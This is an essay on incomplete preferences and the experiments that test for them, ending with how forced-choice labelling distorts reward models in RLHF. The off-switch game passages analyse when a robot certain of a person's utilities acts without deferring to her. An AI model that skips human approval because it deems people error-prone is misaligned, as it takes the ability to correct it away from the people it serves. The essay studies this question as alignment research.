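The argument from grammar also has weaker implications for preferences than for the word "better". Dorr and colleagues think their principle also covers "likes more", so it would rule out preferential gaps if preferring something just means liking it more. But they accept that people can give a comparative a special meaning that allows gaps, as logicians do when they call one claim stronger than another only if the first entails the second. An economist can likewise define preference by what a person is disposed to choose, and English grammar doesn't guarantee that those dispositions are complete.

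The right way to model a person depends on which explanation is correct. If the student is merely ignorant, a single utility function describes what is good for him, and he needs help finding it. If the options are incomparable or on a par, or if it is vague which is better, a set of utility functions is more accurate, because no function in the set describes what is good for him better than the others do.

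### Is it irrational to have gaps?

Some economists classify incomplete preferences as bounded rationality. Wang objects that the student hasn't made a mistake or run out of time to think, and reports that many decision theorists now accept that a rational person can have incomplete preferences. The standard argument against such preferences is that they allow people to make a series of trades that leaves them worse off.

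Suppose a woman has a job as a clarinettist (A+), and someone offers to exchange it for a job as a lawyer (B). She has no preference between them, so she may accept. Someone then offers to exchange B for A, the same clarinettist's job with $10 less in salary. She has no preference between B and A either, so she may accept again. She now has A, although she preferred A+ and could have kept it. If someone offers to restore A+ for $5, she should pay, and then the sequence can start again.

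A woman with circular preferences would be more exposed to loss, because she would want to make every trade. This woman is free to refuse, so the argument shows only that her preferences don't protect her from loss.

She can protect herself by remembering what she has given up and refusing any option she likes less than one of those things. She may still swap A+ for B, but she will then refuse to swap B for A, because she has already given up A+, which she prefers to A.

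This rule keeps her from ending up with anything worse than an option she refused, and it never forces her to turn down something she prefers to what she has. Suppose she has B and someone offers her C, which she prefers to B. If she had already given up something better than C, it would also be better than B, and the rule would have stopped her from taking B. So the rule allows her to take C.

Broome defends a similar idea. Choosing law over a musical career also means choosing it over any worse musical career, so she should stick to that decision unless she repudiates it. If she sincerely changes her mind, he sees nothing irrational in ending up worse off than she could have been. Nien-hê Hsieh adds that constant switching defeats the point of having a career, which usually succeeds only if the person commits to it. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, people can commit themselves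 to one and thereby create new reasons to stay with it. (She also argues that hard choices call for a new approach to AI design.)

The rule makes her choices depend on her past. Two women could have the same preferences and the same job as a lawyer, yet only the one who had given up A+ would have to refuse A. A critic could object that A+ is no longer available, so giving it up yesterday shouldn't affect what it is rational to do today. This dependence on the past is mildly odd, but inventing a preference between law and music to avoid it seems worse.

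## What do experiments show about trade-offs between values?

We made up the weights in the student's table. With w between 0.4 and 0.6, one point for his country is worth between 0.67 and 1.5 points for his mother. A ratio like this is an exchange rate between values, the amount of one that a person would give up for a unit of the other. Experimenters can measure real exchange rates by asking people to choose, to name prices, or to adjust one option until it is as good as another. If a person has a single utility function, all these methods should give roughly the same answer.

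### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971) that people can rank two bets one way when choosing between them and the other way when pricing them. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Each is worth about $3.95 on average. In their first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in several pairs and later named a price for each bet separately. Every time they had chosen the safe bet, 73% of the students put a higher price on the long shot.

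The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that people were careless because they had no money at stake. When they repeated the experiment with real payoffs in 1979, reversals became more common. People who chose the safe bet priced the long shot higher 70% of the time, compared with 56% when the bets were hypothetical. People who chose the long shot priced the safe bet higher only 13% of the time.

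Random error can explain more preference reversals than it seems to. Suppose most people actually prefer the long shot, but some choose the safe bet by mistake. Most of those who made this mistake will put a higher price on the long shot, so they will appear to have reversed their preference.

However, random error can't easily explain why most people favour one bet when choosing and another when pricing. In *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990), Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman offered people an 8/9 chance of $4 or a 1/9 chance of $40. When choosing, 71% took the first bet, but 67% put a higher price on the second. If people are more likely than not to favour the better bet in both tasks, the majority should favour the same bet each time.

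The three researchers also had people choose between each bet and a fixed sum of cash. Someone who prices the long shot at $10 but would rather have $5 in cash has overpriced it. Overpricing of the long shot alone accounted for about two-thirds of the reversals, and circular preferences accounted for only about a tenth. A likely reason for the overpricing is that prices are in dollars, so people setting a price focus more on the size of the prize.

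### What is a life worth?

Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic found a similar problem with lives and money in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988). They told people that about 600 people died in traffic accidents in Israel each year, and described two safety programmes. One would reduce the deaths to 500 and cost $55 million, and the other would reduce them to 570 and cost $12 million. When asked to choose, 67% took the more expensive programme.

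The researchers gave other participants only three of the four figures and asked them to fill in the fourth so that the programmes were equally attractive. Someone who fills in $40 million as the cost of the first programme must think that $55 million is too much. Only 4% gave answers that implied they preferred the expensive programme.

The expensive programme saves 70 more lives for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 a life. So most people who chose a programme valued a life at more than $614,000, and nearly everyone who filled in a figure valued it at less. Tversky and colleagues called this the prominence effect. When people choose, they tend to take the option that is better on the more important attribute, which here is lives. When they fill in a figure, they weigh the attributes more evenly. (The need for a reason may play a part, as in Simonson's explanation of the compromise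 effect, since "it saves more lives" is an easy reason to give.)

Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form a preference only when somebody asks for it, and that the method they use depends on the question. If he is right, most participants in the road-safety experiment had no exchange rate between lives and dollars until they had to produce one, so their answers weren't inaccurate measurements of a single existing rate.

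The experiment with social security numbers gives this view some support. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, reported that people with the highest final digits offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while people with the lowest offered about $16. Yet nearly everyone offered more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one. They could rank similar goods consistently but had no firm idea of what the goods were worth in money. Later replications found much smaller effects, so the opposite majorities are better evidence for Slovic's view.

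Economists who think people have stable preferences reply that people need practice to discover them. In a 1990 experiment by Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu, participants mostly stopped reversing their preferences after a few trades in which the experimenter took money from them whenever they contradicted themselves. James Cox and Grether found in 1996 that reversals became much less systematic when people took part in the same auction five times.

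This improvement could instead come from people following the market price. In *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?* (2003), Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found that people's bids moved towards the prices they had seen in earlier rounds. Moving towards the same price makes people more consistent, whether or not they discover what they want. Practice also helps only with decisions that people make repeatedly, and few people have to choose more than once between staying with a parent and going to war.

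### Things people refuse to price

Some people object to being asked to trade one value against another. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls it a taboo trade-off when someone weighs a value that others hold sacred, such as a child's life, against an ordinary one, such as money. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), he and his colleagues asked participants to judge a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a boy's liver transplant or on equipment and salaries. If the administrator chose to save the boy, participants thought worse of him when he had deliberated for a long time than when he had decided quickly. In another version he could save only one of two sick boys, and participants thought better of him for deliberating, so what they disapproved of in the first version was his weighing the boy's life against money.

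We would expect this indignation from Raz's argument about companionship and money. But someone can refuse to put a price on something without having a preferential gap. A woman who would never let a child die to save money always prefers the child's life, so she can rank the options. Her preferences violate the continuity axiom, because they commit her to refusing any saving that creates even a one-in-a-billion risk of a child's death. Almost nobody lives like that, since parents accept a small risk of a fatal crash when they drive their children to a cheaper supermarket.

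Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner tested how firm these refusals are in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000). They asked about values that people said they would not give up for any benefit, however large. Many participants changed their answers when asked to think of counterexamples, or when the harm was small or unlikely enough. Tetlock similarly found that people who opposed a market in human organs often softened their opposition when they read that it was the only way to save some lives and that the poor would get help to buy organs.

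The organ example is hard to interpret because the new description added information about who would benefit. The road-safety experiment is easier to interpret because both groups considered the same kind of trade-off. People who filled in a missing cost were putting a price on 70 lives, although nobody described the task that way.

Adding money to an offer can also make it less attractive. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues asked Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees about possible peace deals. Each deal required people to give up something that many of them held sacred, such as land or the right of return. Among people who held it sacred, adding money increased anger or support for violence, while a symbolic sacrifice by the other side reduced it. This is a problem for any test that adds cash to make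 an option slightly better, because the person may take the cash as an insult.

### Would £50 settle it?

Offering cash is less likely to offend someone choosing between a walking holiday (A) and a course of piano lessons (B). Suppose a woman chooses each option half of the time, and we know from her other decisions that adding £50 to one of two evenly matched options normally makes her choose it 73% of the time. In the Boltzmann formula, this means that £50 raises β × U by 1. If she is a noisy maximiser who values A and B equally, she should choose A plus £50 over B about 73% of the time.

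If she has a preferential gap, £50 may make no difference, as in the small-improvement argument. The theory of gaps doesn't specify how she will choose without a preference, but if she mentally tosses a coin, she will still take A about half the time.

She might also stay near 50% because a walking holiday and a course of lessons are hard to compare. The £50 figure came from her other decisions, perhaps between pairs of similar holidays. If her β is a fifth as large when the options are dissimilar, £50 raises her chance of taking A to only 55%. The table shows what to expect as the bonus grows, assuming that any gap she has extends to £200.

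| Added to A | Usual β | β a fifth as large | Gap up to £200, settled by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| £50 | 73% | 55% | 50% |
| £100 | 88% | 60% | 50% |
| £250 | 99% | 73% | nearly 100% |
| £500 | nearly 100% | 88% | nearly 100% |

We would need about 780 choices to have an 80% chance of telling 55% from 50%, and she would start remembering her answers long before the end. The larger sums look more promising, because if there is a gap, her choices should stay the same up to £200 and then change sharply. But if the edge of the gap is vague, the change will be gradual, much like the change we would see with a low β.

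Changing moods could have the same effect. Suppose that on some mornings she would pay £300 more for the holiday than for the lessons, and on others £300 more for the lessons. She has a complete ranking every morning, and £50 hardly ever changes it. She would also take A plus £50 over A every time, because her mood affects both equally. So when a small bonus has no effect, we can reject the simple model with one β for every pair of options, but we can't conclude that her ranking has a gap.

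Researchers have tried to get round this by also letting people put off the choice between A and B, say that they don't know, or leave the decision to chance.

### Paying to put off a choice

The economist Thomas Schelling is said to have gone to a shop to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones and left with neither. *Are preferences complete?* (Danan and Ziegelmeyer, 2006) studied this kind of behaviour in an experiment. Participants could choose between a lottery and a sure sum of money immediately and get a slightly larger payout, or choose a week later without the bonus.

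Someone who knows which option she prefers should take the bonus, and so should someone who is indifferent, since either option will do. Participants gave up the bonus often enough that Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that participants' preferences were "significantly incomplete". Participants were risk-averse whether or not the analysis allowed for incomplete preferences.

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that this conclusion assumes that people who can't rank two options like to keep both open. A problem at least as serious is that people may want to keep both open even when they can rank them today. They may expect their tastes to change, or think that another week will help them work out what they want. Indecision still explains the result better than noise or a liking for mixing, but a week of thought might resolve that indecision.

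*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) studied choices between real goods, using five headsets with similar prices but different strengths, such as a famous brand or a wireless connection. Participants saw all 26 possible menus of two or more headsets. One group had to choose a headset from every menu, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, everyone made a final choice from one menu picked at random, and one participant in four won the headset. A winner who had put off the choice lost £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. Changing an earlier choice cost £4 or £6.

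Of the people who could put off choosing, 35% did so at least once, and those who did postponed about 12 choices on average. One participant's answers show what a gap in preferences might look like, with two headsets, v and z, each preferred to headsets w and y but neither preferred to the other. The participant chose v from a menu of v, w and y, and z from a menu of z, w and y, but postponed the choice between v and z, and postponed again when all four were on offer.

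In the first experiment, people could try on the headsets before their final choice, so they might have paid £1 to learn more about them. In the second, waiting gave people no new information, yet they postponed choices about as often as in the first. This makes it harder to explain the postponements as a sensible way to learn more.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues also tested whether people contradict themselves less when they don't have to choose. Among people who could postpone choosing, 71% made choices with no contradictions, compared with 57% of those who had to choose. Much of that gap arises because people who make fewer choices have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves. Someone choosing at random would almost never be consistent across all 26 menus, but would be consistent about 10% of the time across only the menus where people who could postpone made a choice. After the researchers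 subtract these chance rates, the gap falls from 14 percentage points to 4. In a third experiment, with lotteries, they found no significant overall difference in consistency between the two groups.

The link with personality is more persuasive. All participants filled in a questionnaire about how hard they find decisions. When people had to choose, only 47% of the most indecisive third were fully consistent, compared with 70% of the most decisive third. When they could postpone the choice, 78% of the most indecisive third and 72% of the most decisive third were fully consistent. Forced choice therefore seems to cause contradictions mainly in people who find it hard to decide.

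One model assumes that people have incomplete preferences and postpone whenever no headset beats all the others. It fitted 81% of the postponers better than ordinary utility maximisation did, but the comparison favoured it, because ordinary maximisation counts every postponement as an error. The incomplete model fitted only 30% of the postponers perfectly. In the first experiment, the researchers also had to exclude 58 people who had postponed even when the menu contained a single headset, and who therefore can't have been torn between two. Indecision is still the best explanation for many of the others, but some may dislike committing themselves.

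Among people who had to choose, the odds of an inconsistent choice also fell by about 5% with each menu. They received no feedback, so they seem to have been working out their preferences as they chose. This fits both Slovic's view that people construct their preferences and the reply that practice makes preferences more stable.

### Answering "I don't know"

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) let people say directly that they couldn't rank two options. Their 639 participants compared gambles that depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 if it was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. For each pair, participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them the same, or answer "I don't know". They made 50 comparisons this way and repeated the same 50 when they had to pick one gamble.

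To give people a reason to answer honestly, the researchers told them that an algorithm would learn each person's tastes from their answers and select a gamble for them at the end. The algorithm would ignore any comparison answered "I don't know", so people who were unsure could keep a doubtful answer from influencing what they received.

When comparing gambles, 39% of people said at least once that they didn't know, but they gave this answer in only about 3% of comparisons. People seem to have understood the difference between having no ranking and being indifferent. When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two equally and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. People tended to rank gambles equally when the payoffs were similar, and to say they didn't know when the payoffs were very different.

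In another test with 200 new people, the researchers hid some of the payoffs. When the two gambles had different hidden payoffs but were otherwise identical, 36% of people said they didn't know which they preferred. When both gambles had the same hidden payoff, only 3% did, because people could still tell which gamble was better or that the two were the same. When payoffs were written as complicated formulas, about half of the answers were "I don't know". We would expect these results if people answered honestly, but they also show that people say "I don't know" when they lack information or find the arithmetic difficult. The answer may therefore reflect a limit on their thinking rather than a lasting gap in their preferences.

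Uncertainty about the word of the day explains little of the indecision. Of the people who were sure how likely the word was to be a verb, 36% said at least once that they didn't know, compared with 43% of those who were unsure. In a version with known odds, the figure was 37%. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that people were mostly unsure about their own attitudes to risk.

They also report a much larger figure, that up to 98% of people have incomplete preferences. This figure includes everyone who said one gamble was better and then picked the other when they had to choose. People reversed 14% of their stated preferences in this way, and 95% of people reversed at least one.

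That 95% is very weak evidence of gaps. A typical person stated about 45 preferences, so even a 5% chance of accidentally reversing each one would give her a 90% chance of at least one reversal. Nielsen and Rigotti point out that reversals were most common in the comparisons that other people said they couldn't make, with a correlation of about 0.8. But any difficult comparison will produce both more mistakes and more people who say they don't know. Noise explains most of the reversals at least as well as gaps do, while indecision best explains why people explicitly said they couldn't compare some options.

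People also contradict themselves more often when they have to choose. Among forced choices, 4.0% violated transitivity, compared with 1.7% of the strict preferences people gave freely, or 3.3% if we count answers of "the same". About 29% of the forced violations involved a comparison on which the person had earlier said they were indifferent or didn't know, only somewhat more than the 22% of forced choices without a violation.

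In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) criticise the payment scheme because it doesn't guarantee that honesty is a person's best strategy. For example, someone who would like a coin toss between two gambles can't teach the algorithm this. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that their scheme isn't foolproof in theory, but they found no sign that people gamed it.

The share of people who seem indecisive varies greatly with the method. In experiments by Michèle Cohen and colleagues in the 1980s, about 10% said they didn't know, perhaps because the experimenter then chose for them. Robin Cubitt, Daniel Navarro-Martinez and Chris Starmer reported in 2015 that 87% of people were unsure at least once when they compared a lottery with a rising series of sure sums. Those participants also had to give a best estimate, and only that estimate determined what they received, so they gained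 nothing by reporting their range of uncertainty carefully.

Nielsen and Rigotti say their 3% figure is reassuring for economists who study simple gambles. It is weaker evidence about choices between different values, because every gamble pays in money. If people find it hard to compare $14 on one outcome with $19 on another, they may find it much harder to compare a career with a marriage.

### Letting a coin decide

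People often give different answers when they face the same choice again. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) observe that researchers often take this as evidence against stable, complete and transitive preferences. Moods and mistakes could also explain it, but Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) suspected in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* that people sometimes vary their answers on purpose.

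In one experiment, researchers asked people to choose between the same lotteries several times. Some repetitions were far apart, and people didn't know they were coming. Others came three in a row and were announced in advance. When a question is repeated immediately, a person's mood is unlikely to have changed, and she can hardly have forgotten her last answer. Even so, about 70% of people gave different answers to the same question. People who varied their answers in one setting also tended to do so in the other. For some questions, participants could pay a small fee to have a simulated coin flip decide between the lotteries, and some did.

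Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that people randomise deliberately. An expected utility maximiser would never pay for a coin toss between A and B, because the toss is worth the average of the two and so can't be better than both. Someone who strictly prefers the toss to either option violates the independence axiom. She may still have complete preferences and like mixing options, as an investor likes to spread her money.

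A liking for mixing and a preferential gap can also both come from having no single weight. In the student's table, staying scores 5.6 or 4.4 depending on the weight, and fighting scores 4.4 or 5.6. If he judges each option by its lowest score, both are worth 4.4. A coin toss between them averages 5.0 under either weight, so he would pay for one. This cautious rule gives him a complete ranking, but he needs it only because he has no single weight. His willingness to pay for a coin toss therefore doesn't show whether he started with a gap.

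In a later experiment, Agranov and Ortoleva let people choose the probability of getting each of two lotteries, in steps of 10 percentage points. They gradually varied one lottery and looked for the range over which people wanted to mix, meaning they gave both lotteries some chance. Depending on the question, between 50% and 75% of people mixed in a way that fits imprecise preferences. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that the results could be explained equally well if people have complete preferences and like mixing.

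In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) tried to separate the two explanations. Participants could choose a lottery with known odds, choose a bet on the colour drawn from an urn whose contents they didn't know, or leave the choice to a random device. The lottery's odds changed from question to question, while the urn stayed the same.

Suppose a woman thinks the urn gives her a 40% chance of winning. She should take the urn when the lottery offers less than 40% and the lottery when it offers more, so she can be indifferent at only one point in the series. If she lets the device decide at 35%, 40% and 45%, indifference can't explain all three choices. About half of the participants left the choice to the device more than once. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* also reports that mistakes and distorted probabilities don't explain the pattern.

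In a second experiment, the researchers offered the random device at a small price. Someone who strictly prefers to mix should be willing to pay a little for it, but someone who can't rank the urn and the lottery has no clear reason to think a mixture is better than either, so she needn't pay. Among people who repeatedly used the device, about half always refused to pay and about a third always paid. If half of all people mix repeatedly, this suggests that roughly a quarter have gaps in their preferences and a sixth like mixing for its own sake. The estimate assumes that people who like mixing would pay the fee, but those who like it only slightly might not.

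Halevy and colleagues used a design without the fee. They showed people two shapes and had them bet on which was larger. For each shape, participants also compared a bet on that shape with a known chance of winning the same prize. They could give a range of chances for which they would let a coin toss decide between the two.

Suppose a woman gives a range of 45% to 55% for both shapes. She is then at least as happy with a coin toss between the bet on the left shape and a 54% chance of winning as with the 54% chance itself. The same is true for the right shape. If she has complete preferences and likes mixing, she should also be at least as happy with a second coin toss that decides which of these two arrangements she gets as with the 54% chance. But exactly one shape is larger, so an equal mixture of the two bets wins half the time. Averaging that 50% with the 54% chance gives her a 52% chance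 of winning overall, which is worse than 54%. So a liking for mixing can't explain her answers.

Many of the choices in this experiment fitted ordinary expected utility. The others were often incompatible even with a very broad class of complete preferences that allow people to like mixing. People also took longer when they gave a range, and the researchers found that slips and confusion about the task didn't account for the results. Indecision therefore best explains at least some of the choices. Unlike the student's choice, though, these could have been settled by measurement, because everyone wanted the larger prize and was unsure only which shape was larger.

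Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* directly compares three explanations of mixing in an experiment: noise, a liking for mixing, and incomplete preferences. Noise accounted for most of the mixing, and the other two each explained only a small proportion of the observations. This seriously challenges the idea that people usually randomise on purpose. It also means we shouldn't treat the share of people who changed their answers in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment (70%) as an estimate of how many have preferential gaps.

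## What does a system learn from people forced to choose between options they cannot rank?

In the experiments with headsets and gambles, people could postpone a choice, say "I don't know" or leave it to a random device. People who compare answers to train a language model usually have to pick one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual record of a comparison as a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. This format has no way to record that a labeller couldn't rank the two responses.

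### What happens to ties?

In some early data, people didn't have to pick a winner. Christiano and colleagues counted "equally good" as half a win for each clip and left out pairs that people said they couldn't compare.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public data set of about 40,000 comparisons that NVIDIA collected to train reward models. Three to five people judged each pair of responses. They could say that one was slightly better, better or much better than the other, or that neither was valid. They couldn't call the two equal or say that they couldn't rank them.

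The researchers scored the answers from −3 to 3, with no 0, and discarded a pair if anyone thought neither response was valid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three scores that agreed most, dropped the pair if those scores differed by more than 2, and rounded the average to a whole number. The average can round to 0 even though nobody could answer 0, for example when two people find A slightly better and one finds B slightly better. Wang and colleagues published the pairs that rounded to 0 but didn't train their reward models on them.

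The rules remove a lot of disagreement. If the three remaining people disagree about which response is better, their scores are either too far apart or average out to 0, so the pair never reaches the reward model. But the same rules can make indecision look like agreement. Suppose nobody can rank two responses, and each person picks one at random and calls it slightly better. Three people will all pick the same one a quarter of the time. Among five people, at least three always will, and the researchers keep three who do, so the pair enters the training data with a unanimous winner.

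How firm people's preferences seem may also depend on who recruits them. Scores clustered around 0 in the multilingual part of the data, but around −2 and 2 in the other parts, where a different company managed the labellers. Wang and colleagues suggest that this company may have trained people to give stronger judgements, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier.

A tie option would help when two responses are about equally good. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, work out what happens without one. Suppose A is worth 1 more than B, and a labeller who is allowed to call ties picks A 35% of the time, picks B 7% of the time and calls a tie 58% of the time. If she must choose, and flips a coin whenever she would have called a tie, she picks A 64% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model then estimates the gap between A and B as 0.58 instead of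 1.

Liu and colleagues' correction assumes that people call a tie when two responses are worth nearly the same. Someone who can't rank two responses doesn't think they are worth nearly the same, so recording her answer as a tie would still pull the two scores together. Liu and colleagues also had to use language models to label the ties, because human comparisons that include ties are scarce.

### From a near-tie to a fixed rule

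Suppose a woman judges replies by how frank and how tactful they are. Reply A scores 3 for frankness and 1 for tact, and reply B scores 1 and 3. She has no settled view of how much each matters, so whenever she has to choose, she puts a new weight w on frankness, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

A is then worth 3w + (1 − w), or 1 + 2w, and B is worth 3 − 2w. She picks A whenever w is above 0.5, which is half the time. Raising A's frankness to 3.2 lowers that threshold to 0.476, so A's share rises only to 52%.

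A Bradley-Terry model fitted to her choices between the improved A and B scores A 0.095 higher than B, which accurately summarises how she chooses. But a system that gives the reply with the highest score will always give her A, although she would have chosen B 48% of the time.

RLHF usually softens this with a penalty for moving away from the original language model. If the original model gives A and B equally often, the fully trained model gives them in the ratio exp(0.095/λ) to 1, where λ is the weight on the penalty. At λ = 1 it gives A 52% of the time, as she would. At λ = 0.1 it gives A 72% of the time, and at λ = 0.01 more than 99.9%. With little data, which option the model comes to favour is partly luck, because B comes out ahead in 28% of samples of 100 answers.

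The near-tie can also disappear when the data include other replies. Suppose they include a slightly worse copy of the original A, which scores 2.9 for frankness and 0.9 for tact. She always picks A over the copy, and picks the copy over B 47.5% of the time. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting scores predict that A beats B 67% of the time, even though she splits evenly between them. The fitted scores therefore show an attraction effect that is absent from her choices. This happens because A wins 75% of its comparisons and B only 51%, and a single score per reply can't reflect that most of A's wins were against its own inferior copy.

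Her choices between options she can't rank don't always split evenly. Suppose she must choose between a reply that scores 10 for frankness and 0 for tact, and one that scores 3 for both. Some of the weights she uses favour the first reply and others favour the second, so she can't rank them. Yet she picks the first 70% of the time, and the reward model records a clear preference for it.

### A rational person who looks error-prone

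*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves a more general result about a fully rational person with two utility functions, who prefers one option to another only when both functions agree. When forced to choose between options that the functions rank differently, she combines the functions using a weight that varies a little around some usual value t.

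Let d₁ and d₂ be the amounts by which A beats B on the two functions. With weight w, A's overall lead is d₂ + w × (d₁ − d₂). If w is roughly normally distributed, with mean t and standard deviation τ, the lead is too, so

P(A over B) = Φ((t × d₁ + (1 − t) × d₂) / (τ × |d₁ − d₂|)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This has the form of the probit model, with its normally distributed errors. A learner that assumes a single utility function will therefore conclude that she is trying to maximise a weighted average and sometimes slips.

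How often she seems to make a mistake depends on the trade-off between the two values. With t = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, a much narrower spread of weights than in the earlier example, the improved A leads B by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.21, so she picks A 68% of the time. If A were 0.1 better on both values, its average lead would be the same, but she would pick it every time. A learner could use this difference as a clue that she has more than one utility function. A learner that assumes the same β for every comparison would miss the clue, and one that lowers β for her less consistent answers would still treat them as mistakes.

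The result depends on her weight changing from one choice to the next. If she always used w = 0.5, she would look perfectly rational, and the system would record an exchange rate that she adopted only because somebody made her choose.

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the current alignment procedure is "flawed from the start". The algebra alone doesn't justify that verdict, since a slightly wrong account of why somebody wavers could be harmless. Their stronger argument is that the wrong account has a consequence, because a system that models a person as making mistakes has less reason to consult her.

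### When does a system stop asking?

In an assistance game, a machine tries to maximise a person's utility but may not know her utility function. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot with a plan worth U to a woman, where U may be negative. The robot can carry out the plan immediately, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the plan and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

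If she is perfectly rational, she will allow the plan when it is good for her and stop it when it is bad, so even a confident robot loses nothing by waiting for her to decide.

Now suppose she follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, and the robot is certain that U is 0.5. She would allow the plan 62% of the time, so waiting is worth 0.31 on average and acting is worth 0.5, and the robot does better to act without asking. If the robot instead thinks U is equally likely to be 3 or −2, acting is still worth 0.5 on average, but waiting is worth 1.31, because she would usually allow the good plan and stop the bad one.

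Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a formula for a robot whose beliefs about U are normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(she overrules its best guess),

where π(U) is the probability that she allows the plan and π′ is the slope of that curve. Waiting is therefore worth more when the robot is unsure and her decisions depend strongly on U. It is worth less when the robot is confident and she often overrules it. Sometimes the robot is right not to wait. In their example, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool, and it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

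A later paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), also found that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain about what an irrational person wants. Benavoli and colleagues object that the paper unrealistically models irrational people as minimising their own utility. In their version, the robot learns from a person's earlier choices, then compares a new option with what she has now.

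Forcing a rational woman to choose between options she cannot rank makes her look error-prone. A system that is certain of an error-prone person's utilities never does best by deferring to that person. The system may therefore not defer to her, just as it would not defer to a toddler, because she wasn't allowed to say that she couldn't rank two options.

They tested the part about certainty in 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the person's utilities never deferred to her. Robots that also tracked the estimate's uncertainty sometimes deferred. Each simulated person had one utility function and made ordinary random errors, so the simulations don't test what happens when people cannot rank some options.

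When two options are nearly tied, asking loses little value. Suppose the woman already has reply B and the system is certain that the improved A is worth 0.095 more to her. Giving her A immediately is worth 0.095 and asking is worth about 0.05, so even a small independent reason to ask would justify asking. By the formula with β = 1, the system should also ask if it is uncertain enough that the standard deviation of its estimate is above about 0.44.

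Designers can estimate this uncertainty by training several reward models on the same data. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment with ten such models. In one example, a user wanted help with an outdoor running routine. Both responses were questions, the first about what kind of running the user was interested in and the second about what kind of program they were looking for. The first response's lead averaged 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.22. By the same formula, a system that used both figures would ask, whereas one that used only the average would treat the tiny lead as certain.

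Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that options are incomparable. They prove that if a rational person can say this, a robot's choice to defer to her is never dominated by acting or doing nothing, even when the robot is certain of her utilities. But this guarantee fails if she also makes mistakes, as real people do. Their theorems therefore suggest that a robot's uncertainty about people's utilities protects them more reliably than letting them say that options are incomparable.

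### One booking, three states of mind

Forced choices can also mislead a system that always asks. Wang imagines choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. Someone could make the same Lisbon booking because she already preferred it, because she couldn't rank the cities and picked one arbitrarily, or because she started without a preference and formed one by thinking the choice over.

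A system planning her next holiday should treat these cases differently. If she prefers Lisbon, it can suggest Lisbon again. If she picked arbitrarily, it has no reason to favour Lisbon and might as well show her both. If she formed her preference by deliberating, a system that had booked for her beforehand would have skipped the deliberation that produced it. Watching her choose again would help only a little in telling these cases apart, since she might switch to Barcelona because her mood had changed, or return to Lisbon out of habit rather than preference.

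Wang argues that AI agents designed as optimisers can't identify such cases. An agent that adds up weighted scores always finds a winner or an exact tie. Another common method, Pareto optimisation, lists every option that can't be improved on one objective without losing on another. It would list both cities, but also a dreadful holiday that costs £1 less than a wonderful one. An evenly split prediction doesn't identify such a case either, because the agent may be uncertain or the options may be equally good.

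Adding an "incommensurable" answer to the form may not solve the problem. Wang doubts that most people could reliably distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty, and thinks a few trained experts would be unrepresentative. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, people could tell indifference from having no ranking, but they also said "I don't know" when they merely lacked information. This supports Wang's doubt about uncertainty but not the one about indifference.

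### Disagreements and circles

An even split can also come from two groups of people with firm preferences. Suppose half the labellers always give frankness a weight of 0.8 and the other half always give it 0.2. The first group always chooses A and the second always chooses B, and raising A's frankness to 3.2 changes no one's choice. A system that could identify who was asking could give each of these people the reply she prefers, but it couldn't do that for someone who has no preference.

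Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell studied this problem in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data, such as who the labeller is or which value she has in mind. They proved that when there is hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks options by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. This is why an inferior copy could lift A above B. The same would happen if the weights varied between people rather than within one person.

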